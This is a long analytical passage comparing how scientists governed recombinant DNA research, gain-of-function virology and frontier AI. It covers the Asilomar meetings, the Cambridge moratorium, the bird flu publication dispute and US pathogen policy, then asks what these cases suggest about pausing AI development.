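On June 23, 1976, the day the NIH released its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing about a containment laboratory that Harvard planned to build. GBH's *Fifty years later Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026) recounts that the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, had been comparing the research to Frankenstein and insisted that he wasn't joking. MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976) records him telling the scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning their abbreviations, because most people in the room were laypeople.

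After a second hearing on July 7, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed the two strictest levels of physical containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. It also created a review board. Some people wanted the board to include supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, but the city manager rejected this in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976) because he thought it would create antagonism, and he chose only neutral citizens.

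The board's eight members heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. In January 1977 they unanimously found that the research could go ahead safely under rules only slightly stricter than the NIH's, The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports. Dalton reports in *DNA, Eventually* that Vellucci wanted to extend the ban by 90 days and the council settled on 30. In February the council rejected Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban and enacted most of the board's recommendations, Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research*.

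These hearings came too late to influence Asilomar or the first NIH guidelines, but they are the clearest case of outsiders changing what researchers did. Biologists in Cambridge could not do the restricted experiments during the ban. The hearings also weaken the argument that laypeople would have made agreement impossible, because the board's members studied the subject and reached nearly the same conclusion as the experts. Still, the close vote in July shows that the scientists had some reason to be nervous, since a slightly different council might have been less patient.

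### Violations and private companies

The known violations of the NIH guidelines ranged from careless to serious. At UCSF, postdoctoral researcher Axel Ullrich used a plasmid called pBR322 to work on the rat insulin gene. He believed the NIH had cleared it, but the agency had approved it without yet certifying it for use. Yi treats this as a mistake made during a commercially driven race to clone insulin. The university investigated only after rumours had spread, so its ordinary checks had evidently missed the problem. Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?* also discusses experiments at Harvard that went ahead without the required agreement between the university and the NIH.

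The most serious case involved human genetic engineering, which Baltimore had excluded from the discussion at Asilomar. In the summer of 1980, Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) used recombinant genes in experiments on patients in Israel and Italy who had thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder. He had permission from neither his university nor the NIH. The NIH found that he had violated its guidelines and the federal rules protecting human subjects, and withheld $162,283 in funding, according to the Departmental Appeals Board's decision on UCLA's appeal, *UCLA School of Medicine, DAB No. 340 (1982)*.

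The NIH was therefore willing to use its control over funding, and scientists considering similar experiments had good reason to take notice. But the NIH penalized Cline only after he had experimented on the patients, and no one can tell from these cases how often researchers broke the rules without being caught.

A company that funded its research entirely with its own money had no federal grant to lose. Boyer and the investor Robert Swanson founded Genentech in April 1976, two months before the NIH issued its guidelines, to make products such as human insulin. Critics complained that the guidelines did not cover such firms. According to *Letter from Norman J. Latker to Holders of HEW Institutional Patent Agreements*, the administration at one point proposed a bill that would have required researchers to register recombinant DNA projects before starting them, whoever funded the work. Cohen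 was heavily involved in opposing legislative control of the research, and Congress never passed a restrictive national law.

Berg and Singer count this as one of the benefits of scientists' prudence. It probably did benefit university researchers, since the NIH could relax guidelines much faster than Congress could amend a law. It also meant that no national law required private companies to follow the guidelines. Fredrickson wrote in 1991 that the guidelines governed both public and private use of the technology, so companies seem to have accepted them in practice by then. Companies in Cambridge had less choice, because a city ordinance, unlike a condition on a grant, applies to a laboratory whoever funds it.

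## Gain-of-function research: virologists under outside pressure

In the 1970s, molecular biologists warned about their own experiments, mostly before anyone had done them. When bird flu research caused similar alarm in 2011, the virologists had already finished the main experiments, and much of the criticism came from outside their field.

Gain-of-function experiments give an organism new or stronger properties. Many are harmless, and the dispute is about those that could make a pathogen more dangerous. These are a clear case of dual-use research, whose results can be used for both good and harm.

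### The bird flu papers

In the early 2000s, the H5N1 bird flu virus killed an estimated 60% of the people known to have caught it but rarely passed from one person to another, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). Two NIH-funded groups wanted to know whether the virus could become transmissible between people. Ron Fouchier led one of them, at Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other, at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. Kazinform's *Virus experiments risk unleashing global pandemic, study warns* explains that both groups made strains that spread between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans, in neighbouring cages.

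In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the papers' conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. The board could not compel them to comply, but the journals delayed publication while the debate continued.

Kawaoka answered in *Nature* that H5N1 was already evolving in the wild and might become transmissible on its own, so it would be irresponsible not to study how. This is close to the replaceability argument, with nature in place of a rival lab. It is stronger in one respect, because no agreement can stop a virus from evolving. But such a strain might have taken centuries to evolve naturally, or might never have evolved, whereas the laboratory strains existed by 2011.

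On January 20, 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced that they would stop this kind of work for 60 days, and they later extended the pause to a year. They maintained throughout that the experiments were safe and valuable, and said they wanted time to explain the benefits and let governments discuss the matter. It is debatable whether this counts as taking responsibility, because they stopped at least partly to calm other people's alarm. Still, no law made them stop, and a year is a long time to pause research in a competitive field.

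The biosecurity board changed its mind in March 2012, after seeing revised papers and hearing more about the risks and benefits. Its members voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Michael Osterholm, who had voted against publishing Fouchier's, complained that officials had chosen the meeting's agenda and speakers to get this result. There was also no workable way to give the withheld details only to the health officials who needed them.

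Few life scientists seem to have shown such restraint before. In 2007, the National Academies and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) invited 10,000 AAAS members in the life sciences to take a survey on dual-use research. They published the results in 2009 as *A Survey of Attitudes and Actions on Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences*. Fewer than a fifth completed the survey. About 15% of respondents said they had changed their work because of worries about misuse, for example by dropping a project, avoiding a collaboration or keeping a result to themselves.

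That is fewer than 300 people, and scientists who care about misuse were probably more likely to answer, so the true share in the profession may be well below 15%. But respondents reported what they had done as well as what they thought, and many had acted when no rule required it. Evidence on conduct since then comes mainly from pauses and official reviews.

### Whether the work was basic or applied

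The Dutch government told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his paper to an American journal, because the knowledge in it could be used in weapons. He applied under protest and received the licence in April 2012. Erasmus then challenged the requirement in court.

European export rules exempt basic scientific research, which they define as work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles and not to reach a specific practical goal. Erasmus argued that the exemption covered Fouchier's study. In September 2013 a district court disagreed because the study had a practical aim. An appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, without deciding whether the research was basic.

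The virologists largely caused their own difficulty. When they defended the risks of the experiments, they stressed practical benefits, such as recognising dangerous strains in birds and preparing vaccines. When the government wanted a licence, they called the same experiments basic research. Both descriptions were partly true, as they were for the 1982 panel on scientific secrecy, but the virologists switched between them when the work had not changed. The district court held them to the practical benefits they had used to justify the work.

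Scientific American's *A Call for Urgent Talks on Mutant Flu-Strain Research* reports that the European Society for Virology protested to the European Commission that export law was the wrong way to regulate sensitive research. The objection had merit because export controls exist mainly to keep knowledge from people who would build weapons. They do little about accidents, and an export official is poorly placed to judge how a flu study could benefit public health. The society also asked the Commission to consider other forms of oversight, so it was not rejecting government involvement altogether.

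Some virologists became more open about their plans. *The consequences of a lab escape of a potential pandemic pathogen* (Sylvester, 2014) reports that 22 of them announced in 2013, in letters to *Science* and *Nature*, that they wanted to do similar work on another bird flu virus, H7N9. The letters gave outsiders a chance to object before the experiments were done, which they had not had in 2011. Critics did object, because the virologists had announced their plans without offering to let anyone else decide on them.

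### Two statements in the summer of 2014

In 2014 a series of mistakes with anthrax, smallpox and bird flu at US government laboratories made accidents a more pressing worry than terrorism. On July 14, the Cambridge Working Group (2014), made up of scientists and others who had met at Harvard, issued a statement. A rival group, Scientists for Science, soon published its own. The 36 initial signatories of the rival statement included Fouchier and Kawaoka, according to CIDRAP's *Scientists voice support for research on dangerous pathogens*.

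The Cambridge group began by pointing out that "even the most secure laboratories" are fallible. It wrote that incidents with regulated pathogens were happening more than twice a week in American academic and government laboratories. Most such incidents infect nobody. From 2004 to 2010, laboratories reported 727 incidents and 11 infections. But the group worried mainly about what a single infection could do if the virus was new and spread easily. RT Magazine's *Scientists call for limit on creating dangerous pathogens* quotes its call for experiments that create such viruses to be "curtailed" until somebody had assessed their risks and benefits quantitatively, objectively and credibly, and compared the experiments with safer ones.

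Scientists for Science were "confident" that research on dangerous pathogens could be done safely. They pointed to the money already spent on high-containment laboratories, training and regulation. They wrote that the best defence was to run these laboratories well, "as opposed to limiting the types of experiments that are done" (quoted in Relias Media, *Lab incidents divide scientists on research on potential pandemic agents*, 2014).

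The statements also differ on who should be in charge. Scientists for Science thought that funding agencies, expert reviewers and biosafety committees were already assessing the risks, and that any further discussion needed people with technical experience of infectious agents. The Cambridge group wanted a new assessment that outsiders would find credible, and suggested a modern version of Asilomar as a starting point. This would move the decision from the people who did the experiments to other scientists.

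They disagreed about benefits too. The Cambridge group counted a benefit if people could expect it in advance and couldn't get it more safely. Scientists for Science replied that the results of such research are "often unanticipated and accrue over time", which makes it hard to weigh risks against benefits accurately. That is true of much good science, but it is awkward for their position, because nobody can be confident that the benefits are greater if nobody can weigh them against the risks.

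The Cambridge group's demand has a similar weakness. The Congressional Research Service cites researchers who doubt that any assessment could settle the matter reliably, because the data are missing and people differ in how much risk they will tolerate. If they are right, curtailing experiments until a credible assessment appears could mean curtailing them permanently. Like the other group, the Cambridge group had chosen a standard that would favor its own position if the evidence stayed poor.

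Estimates of the risk depend heavily on their starting assumptions. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, assumed that a high-containment laboratory has about a 0.2% chance of an accidental infection each year. Ten laboratories working for ten years would then have a 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18%, chance of at least one such infection. If each infection has a 10% chance of spreading widely, the programme has nearly a 2% chance of starting a pandemic. If that pandemic killed ten million people, the expected death toll from the programme would be about 180,000.

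Fouchier objected that his laboratory had much better precautions than the laboratories behind the 0.2% figure, such as extra containment and vaccinated staff, and he estimated a risk many orders of magnitude lower. He was right that an average can mislead about an unusually careful laboratory. But even if his laboratory and nine others were each a hundred times safer than average, the same calculation would give about 2,000 expected deaths, so the benefits would have to be substantial. His estimate also depended on his staff following the rules, which outsiders would find hard to check.

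The two camps were less separate than their statements suggest. NIH's *Gain of Function Deliberative Process Written Public Comments* (2022) includes a joint comment from two scientists who had both signed the Cambridge statement, one of whom had also signed the other camp's statement. They saw important benefits in the research and opposed a moratorium, but worried about safety. Both sides also had money at stake. Charles Stack, a charter member of the Cambridge group, wrote in NIH's *Combined Public Comment Nov 2014* (2014) that the funding would be better spent on watching for new pathogens in animals and people and on a universal flu vaccine.

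### The funding pause and three reviews

On October 17, 2014, the White House suspended new funding for gain-of-function experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It also asked researchers to pause work they had already begun, whoever was paying for it. The NIH's infectious disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects it thought the pause covered. The Congressional Research Service later could not determine with certainty which projects had stopped.

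The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) introduced a review framework. Funding agencies had to refer a proposal if it was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic. A panel then gave the agency a non-binding recommendation. By January 2023, HHS had reviewed three proposals, all referred by the NIH, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*. The reviewers approved new work by Kawaoka's and Fouchier's groups. Most people learned of the approvals from a report in *Science* in February 2019.

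Three reviews in five years could mean that few researchers wanted to do such experiments, perhaps because the framework put them off. It could also mean that the people who screened proposals rarely thought one qualified. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, leaned towards the second explanation. Its report *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) found that the policy didn't make clear how HHS reviewed proposals and had gaps that might let risky research escape review. HHS had not said how likely an outcome had to be before someone could "reasonably" anticipate it, so a researcher and a grant officer who both wanted a project to go ahead had considerable freedom to decide that it didn't qualify.

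### Enhanced compared with what?

Much of the argument about responsibility has therefore become an argument about what counts as gain of function. In the broadest sense, a virus gains a function whenever it acquires a new or stronger ability, which happens constantly in nature. The rules of 2014 and 2017 covered only a small part of the research that fits this definition. A virologist could truthfully describe her methods as gain-of-function research and still tell an official that she did none, if the official meant the kind covered by the rules.

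The hardest part of deciding what counts as an enhancement is choosing the baseline. Before the pandemic, researchers at the Wuhan Institute of Virology put spike proteins from other coronaviruses into a bat coronavirus, with support from an NIH grant to the EcoHealth Alliance, a research non-profit. The modified virus could infect human cells. Some critics thought the 2014 pause should have covered this work. Others replied that the original virus could already infect human cells, so the researchers had enhanced nothing, and the NIH reportedly agreed that the work fell outside the rules.

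A team at Boston University had the same dispute in 2022 after combining the spike protein of the Omicron variant with an early strain of the COVID-19 virus. The combined virus killed 80% of infected laboratory mice. The university argued that it was less dangerous than the early strain, which killed all of the mice. Critics compared it with Omicron, which killed none. Both comparisons were accurate, and the definition gave no reason to prefer either one.

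In 2021 Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH's infectious disease institute, told the Senate that the NIH had not funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan, and Senator Rand Paul insisted that it had. Fauci was using the official definition and Paul a wider one, so more arguing would not have settled the matter. They would have done better to ask whether anyone had thought carefully, before making the new viruses, about what they might do. Researchers have a general duty not to be negligent, whether or not an experiment falls under a funding rule.

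### Virologists defend their field

COVID-19 made these disputes political. According to the Congressional Research Service, a House subcommittee concluded in December 2024 that the virus had probably come from a laboratory or research accident, while its minority members thought a natural origin was also still plausible. Knowing the origin would matter a great deal for blaming particular people, and a laboratory origin would justify higher estimates of the risk of accidents. The origin matters less for what virologists owe the public now, because an experiment can be reckless even if nothing escapes, and proof of a natural origin would not show that laboratories are safe.

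In January 2023, 156 virologists defended their field in *Virology under the Microscope* (Goodrum and colleagues). They wrote that a "small but vocal group" had confused reasonable questions about safety with uncertainty about where COVID-19 came from, and that the public had come to condemn virology as a whole. They explained that gain-of-function methods had helped scientists develop vaccines and viruses that attack cancer. They also described the layers of US oversight and warned against new rules that would slow preparations for the next pandemic.

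Goodrum and colleagues were right that the two questions differ. Their argument from benefits is weaker, because it counts the benefits of gain-of-function research in the broad sense, while most critics object only to the small part that could make a pandemic more likely. A cancer treatment that came from the broader research doesn't justify making a flu virus more transmissible. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, had told a Senate hearing in August 2022 that the dangerous kind had no practical civilian use. That was an overstatement, since some flu experts say they use its findings to decide which bird viruses need a vaccine.

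The virologists' account of oversight was also badly timed. The GAO published its criticisms that same month, and the biosecurity board, which includes virologists, recommended extending oversight to more pathogens and ending blanket exemptions for vaccine and surveillance work. AIHA's *Report Addresses Biosafety of Pathogen Research* (2024) describes a 2024 report from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that accepted that research on dangerous pathogens is important but wanted stringent precautions for newly discovered ones. The Bulletin's report also called for research into what causes spills and splashes, which anyone confident in existing biosafety should also want.

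### From review to prohibition

The government responded to these criticisms in May 2024 with a broader policy, due to take effect on May 6, 2025. In an executive order on May 5, 2025, President Trump told officials to replace it within 120 days and to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. The NIH suspended projects in June. The replacement arrived on July 20, 2026, more than ten months late.

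*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) forbids federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, where earlier rules had required only a review. The ban applies to research that could have "significant negative societal consequences" and that seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent more transmissible or resistant to treatment. It covers any biological agent, whether or not the agent could cause a pandemic. Research that might produce one of the outcomes can still receive federal funding if an independent review body first finds that it falls outside the ban.

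The policy gives individual scientists a good deal of responsibility. Before applying for funding, the lead researcher has to decide whether the proposal meets the definition and confirm the decision in writing. She must keep checking as the work goes on, and if it may have become prohibited research, she has to stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. If she fails to recognise this, she may lose her funding and be barred from federal life science grants for up to five years.

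The policy therefore punishes negligence as well as recklessness. Research counts as having the potential for a bad outcome if scientists with relevant expertise would expect that outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood", which is close to Douglas's standard. The person who wants to do the experiment makes the first judgement, although the review body may audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project is not covered by the policy.

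SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation worry that the wording is too vague. Lipsitch thinks the policy could be either too lax or too strict, according to a Chinese report, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, told that outlet's source that the policy was meant to chill all infectious disease research. Vague rules with heavy penalties give careful people a reason to avoid a whole subject, including its safe parts.

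The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) objected that the prohibition would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the country should invest in facilities and training instead. Scientists for Science took nearly the same position in 2014. That consistency counts in the position's favour, but microbiologists' interests have not changed much since then either, which may also explain it.

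Like the recombinant DNA guidelines, the policy depends mainly on federal money. Institutions that receive any federal money for life science research must also report dangerous work funded by others. Those that receive none are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, and stopping all such research would take a new law, according to the policy. A 2023 estimate cited by the Congressional Research Service puts about a quarter of American research on human pathogens in the private sector. The policy also does not restrict purely computational research unless it involves a country or organisation of concern, although Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that officials will monitor the use of AI in biology.

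As of December 2026, the prohibition is official policy, but the system for deciding what it covers is incomplete. NIH's July notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), keeps every flagged project paused until the agency sets its own requirements. The policy's 120-day deadline for guidance passed on November 17. A week later, Harvard Medical School was still telling researchers to watch for the guidance in its *Regulatory and Policy Changes*, which listed none from NIH.

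About half of the 40 projects covered by the pause concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is usually treatable. Few people had tuberculosis in mind when they argued about bird flu in 2011. But studying how the bacterium resists drugs can mean producing resistant strains, and resistance to treatment is one of the seven outcomes. The researchers have waited about a year and a half to learn whether the government considers their work dangerous.

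## How far the biology cases carry over to AI

The NIH could halt the tuberculosis projects because it was paying for them. No agency can halt most frontier AI research that way, because companies fund it themselves. AI researchers have still looked to biology for a model of responsible conduct, and three times they have borrowed from the 1975 meeting at Asilomar.

### A panel, a set of principles and a letter

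In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Andrew Ng and Barbara Grosz. The panel met at Asilomar in February 2009. Its co-chairs wrote in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) that they chose the site mainly because it was a fabulous place to reflect, and partly because of the biologists' earlier meeting there. They shared the biologists' aim of social responsibility, but "the symbolism stops there". The biologists had met during a moratorium, after a sudden advance, whereas AI had progressed so gradually that its own researchers found the pace somewhat disappointing.

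The AAAI panel asked nobody to stop or delay anything. Its members doubted that AI would start designing ever more intelligent AI, or that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale, and they suggested explaining to outsiders why such outcomes were unlikely. Berg's group had warned the public about a danger the public hadn't noticed, but the AAAI panel thought films had made people too worried about AI and wanted to calm them. The panel also called for research on verifying how complex systems behave, and on the chance that criminals or hostile governments would use AI to attack people's computers.

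*One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traces the long-running project of that name back to the panel. Selman, in *Intelligence Explosion*, recalls that the panel's members saw no great urgency in 2009 and found the warnings, which came from outside AI, too alarmist. Five years later a good fraction of researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception had started to work. In 2023 Selman and two other members, Alan Mackworth and Michael Wellman, signed a letter asking for a pause.

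The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind that letter, campaigns on catastrophic risks from technology. In January 2017 it held its own conference at Asilomar, where researchers and executives agreed on 23 principles. Each principle had the support of at least 90% of participants, according to the institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017). The ninth of its *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) describes the people who design and build advanced AI as "stakeholders in the moral implications" of what it does and how others use or misuse it, with both a duty and a chance to influence those implications.

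Anyone who accepts the ninth principle, which covers misuse, has given up the claim that a tool is neutral and only its user answers for it. But "stakeholder" is a weak word, because people can have a stake in something without having to answer for it. Nobody can tell whether a developer has failed to shape the moral implications of her work, whereas a biologist in 1975 knew whether she was breaking the rule against pipetting by mouth. Signers could also have serious doubts. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed that researchers shouldn't assume upper limits on AI's abilities, but said that principle bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was coming soon.

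The principles have 5,720 signatures, and a California resolution on LegiScan reproduces them. There is less evidence that they changed anyone's work. In *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute quoted its own principle that people should manage advanced AI with care and resources that match its importance, and complained that this "is not happening".

That letter, published on March 22, 2023, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include every key actor, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs didn't act quickly. A footnote listed gain-of-function research among the technologies on which society had already "hit pause", although American officials had ended their funding pause in 2017. The Future of Life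 Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) answered the question of whether anyone had done something like this before with "Look no further than the 1975 Asilomar Conference".

The comparison leaves out who signed each letter. Cohen and Boyer signed the 1974 letter while they were leading the field in cloning genes, so its request applied to their own work. The 2023 letter was aimed at what the institute called "a very small pool of actors", and few of its signatories belonged to that pool, so most were asking other people to stop. Newser's *Open Letter Demands AI Labs Pause Sophisticated Work* (2023) reports that TechCrunch looked through the early names and found nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic.

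For *Why They're Worried*, a student project at MIT, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories of the letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, heard from 37 and interviewed 21. Almost none had signed with much hope of a pause. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Most wanted to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public, and one thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. The sample is small and may not represent the other signatories, but their answers fit what happened next, when the letter attracted enormous attention and no frontier lab adopted the pause.

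### The three cases side by side

The cases differ in much more than who signed.

| | Recombinant DNA, 1971–77 | Gain-of-function research, 2011–26 | Frontier AI, 2009–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who raised the alarm | Biologists in the field, before most of the experiments | Mainly a government advisory board and scientists in other fields, after the main experiments | At first people outside the field, later some of its leading researchers and lab staff |
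| Harms that insiders admitted | Infection and ecological damage; they set aside human engineering, weapons and commerce | Accidents and misuse, which many virologists thought existing safeguards could handle | A wide range, from bias to extinction, with little agreement on which matter |
| Who paid | Mostly the NIH | Mostly governments | Mostly companies and their investors |
| Who could enforce a pause | The NIH through grants; cities through ordinances | Governments through grants and, in the Netherlands, export licences | Executives in their own companies; governments through law |
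| How easily work could move | Easily, since it needed only benchtop equipment | Less easily, since it needed high-containment laboratories | Ideas and staff move easily; the largest training runs need huge computing facilities |
| What insiders stood to lose | Time, scientific priority and, for a few, commercial prospects | Grants, papers and sometimes a whole line of research | Salaries, shares and their company's lead |
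| Physical containment | Largely possible, with help from weakened bacteria | Possible, but one escape could start a pandemic | Partial before release; impossible once strangers have copied a model's weights |

One row favours AI, because a few companies with enormous computing facilities should be easier to find and monitor than biologists with benchtop equipment in ordinary city laboratories. So the number of places where people could carry on cannot be the main reason AI is hard to pause.

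### Control by a public funder

One explanation is that scientists restrain themselves when a public body funds their work and can stop. The National Library of Medicine notes that the NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withhold its support. Biologists were also used to taking guidance from NIH committees. AI companies have no equivalent public body.

The biology cases contain some evidence against this explanation. Biologists observed the 1974 moratorium before the NIH had any guidelines to enforce. Biotechnology companies seem to have followed the guidelines the NIH later issued, although they had no grants to lose. The 2017 review framework also suggests that a funder's rules can make little difference, because it gave American officials control over gain-of-function grants, but they sent only three proposals through it in about five years.

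Funding therefore better explains why the biologists' restraint lasted than why it began. It also has little effect without conditions attached. The computer scientists Do and colleagues interviewed all worked at universities and mostly thought about harm when a grant application or a conference required it.

### Commercial competition

Another explanation is that AI researchers keep going because their employers are racing for customers. Paul Berg thought industry would ruin the method he had helped invent. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) quotes his 2008 warning that once company scientists dominate a field "it will simply be too late". The paper also describes a reunion in 2000 at which many of the original organisers and others agreed that the old model no longer suited biotechnology, partly because powerful commercial interests had undermined scientists' claim to govern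 themselves.

This explanation would be doubtful if researchers in a field with no market resisted limits just as hard, or if rival companies stopped without a law requiring it. The first has happened. Cobb (2025) points out in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that gain-of-function research "has no commercial implications", yet many virologists have fought restrictions on it for over a decade. The second has happened only briefly, when OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training during their investigations in 2026.

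Scientists also compete for credit. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked his colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission, and those who wanted recognition refused, according to *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* in Issues in Science and Technology. Some journals later held papers back. Soviet physicists noticed that fission papers were missing from the *Physical Review*, took this as confirmation that fission weapons were possible, and pressed their government harder to act.

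So competition matters with or without a market, but companies also limit what a researcher can decide alone, a constraint that neither the virologists nor Szilard's colleagues faced. Berg could postpone an experiment in his own laboratory. A researcher at a frontier lab who comes to the same conclusion can argue or leave, but her employer decides whether the training run goes ahead.

### Hazards that fit a procedure

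According to Blue and Hogan, Berg thought Asilomar succeeded because the participants concentrated on plausible risks that technical experts could address. The participants could match each kind of experiment with precautions such as gloves, air locks or weakened bacteria. AI developers have no comparable list of precautions that make it safe to train an agent that deceives people, and no such list could cover the concentration of power.

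Having good containment does not fully explain whether researchers accept limits. Virologists had some of the best containment in science, and in 2014 Scientists for Science used it as a reason not to restrict the types of experiments. A procedure like containment can help a field take responsibility, but it can also give researchers a reason to carry on unchanged.

A pause needs a way to end as well as a clear rule, because people have less to fear from starting one if they can see how it will end. The pause letter had a clear rule for when to stop, and the Future of Life Institute suggested measuring a system's power by the computation used to train it. But labs would have had to use the pause to work out how to start again safely, whereas the Asilomar organisers gave biologists a way to resume work after seven months.

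These three cases aren't enough to separate the explanations properly, because frontier AI is private, fiercely competitive and hard to contain, and so differs from recombinant DNA in all three respects at once. A better test would be publicly funded research with no market and a hazard that nobody knew how to contain.

### Mirror life

Biologists recently dealt with a similar case, that of mirror organisms. Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves, but living things build their proteins and DNA from only one form of each. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms. It might get past immune systems, which evolved to recognise the normal forms, and few natural predators could digest it.

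In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria unless strong new evidence showed that they would be safe. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell but gave it up after studying the risks, which counts as taking responsibility in the full sense. Connecticut Public (2025) quotes her on the difference from 1975, when people worried about combining the properties of existing organisms, not about being able to "engineer something that doesn't exist in nature from scratch".

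The group did not trust containment, including safeguards engineered into the bacteria themselves, but it still addressed the hazard by opposing the work. This counts against the view that scientists only take on hazards they can turn into a procedure. No funder had forced the group to speak. The commercial explanation fits the case better, because there was no market for mirror bacteria, and the group did not oppose work on the individual mirror molecules that drug developers want. Cobb concludes more generally that people should debate a technology before it becomes a commercial reality, and he thinks it is already too late to do much to restrict AI.

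The scientists who warned about mirror life also had less to give up than the lab staff Bengio is now appealing to. They thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away, so most of them had no experiment to abandon. Nobody knows how well their restraint would hold if a rival were close to creating the bacteria.

AI researchers did not benefit from being early, though. In 2009 they were in much the same position as the mirror-life group. The danger was distant, there was no race to build general-purpose systems, and they would have given up little by making a promise. They made none because they didn't believe in the danger. By the time many of them did, companies had billions of dollars at stake. Early warning depends on people taking a hazard seriously before there is much evidence for it, and sensible people are inclined to dismiss a hazard at that stage.

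### Asilomar as a model

UNN's *A balance between progress and security* reports that Geoffrey Hinton has called what the biologists did "a good model to study". Katja Grace, who later led the AI Impacts survey, wrote a case study of Asilomar in 2015. According to *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016), she found that the biologists, like people worried about AI, were dealing with fairly new risks and complicated reasoning about them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses Asilomar to argue that careful controls need not hold science back, since decades of research followed "without a single documented public health incident".

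That record shows that precautions didn't ruin the field, but it doesn't show that they prevented a disaster. Sandwalk (2007), a biology blog, draws the opposite lesson and complains that scientists had to live with needless restrictions for a decade. The biologists relaxed their precautions after a few years. If AI is as dangerous as Hinton thinks, its developers can't count on doing the same, and they can learn little from the biologists' experience about how much keeping precautions in place would hold them back.

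Blue and Hogan reject the model altogether. They argue that it lets a technology's developers decide what everyone else discusses, and that the 2017 conference made this worse. Publicly funded scientists led the original meeting, while wealthy people and institutions with a financial interest in AI ran the later one. They also think the institute used its principles to shift attention from present harms to the distant future.

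The contrast between the two meetings is too simple, since Stanford had a patent application pending in 1975. Several of the 2017 principles also deal with present concerns such as privacy and the use of AI in courts. But Blue and Hogan rightly point out that six prominent critics of AI's present harms, including Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, neither attended the conference nor signed the principles. Hurlbut predicts more generally that self-regulation wins scientists some autonomy at first but ends in distrust.

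An article in Issues in Science and Technology argues instead that the scientists' own rules were only a small part of what made recombinant DNA acceptable. Citizens in Ann Arbor, Princeton, Berkeley and other towns also worked out local regulations. Cambridge went beyond the federal rules by requiring a biohazards committee and regular inspections, and it still became a world centre of biotechnology. The presence of Harvard and MIT may explain that success, but the rules evidently didn't prevent it. AI is harder to govern locally. Cambridge could inspect every laboratory that might endanger its residents, but a model trained in another country can reach them over the internet.

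About 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary, this time including social scientists, activists and members of Indigenous groups. They discussed AI in biotechnology and mirror life at length. The organisers had also raised gain-of-function research, but Cobb, who was there, says it got little discussion. Participants later published 27 "entreaties", each of which needed support from only 10% of attendees.

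Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) compares the two meetings using the philosophy of speech acts, which studies what people do by saying things. In 1975 the scientists made a promise about their own experiments, and the NIH could turn it into a rule. The 2025 meeting made an entreaty, a request to other people that did not commit its signatories to anything. The 1974 moratorium differs in the same way from the AI pause letter and from the letter that frontier lab employees sent in July 2026.

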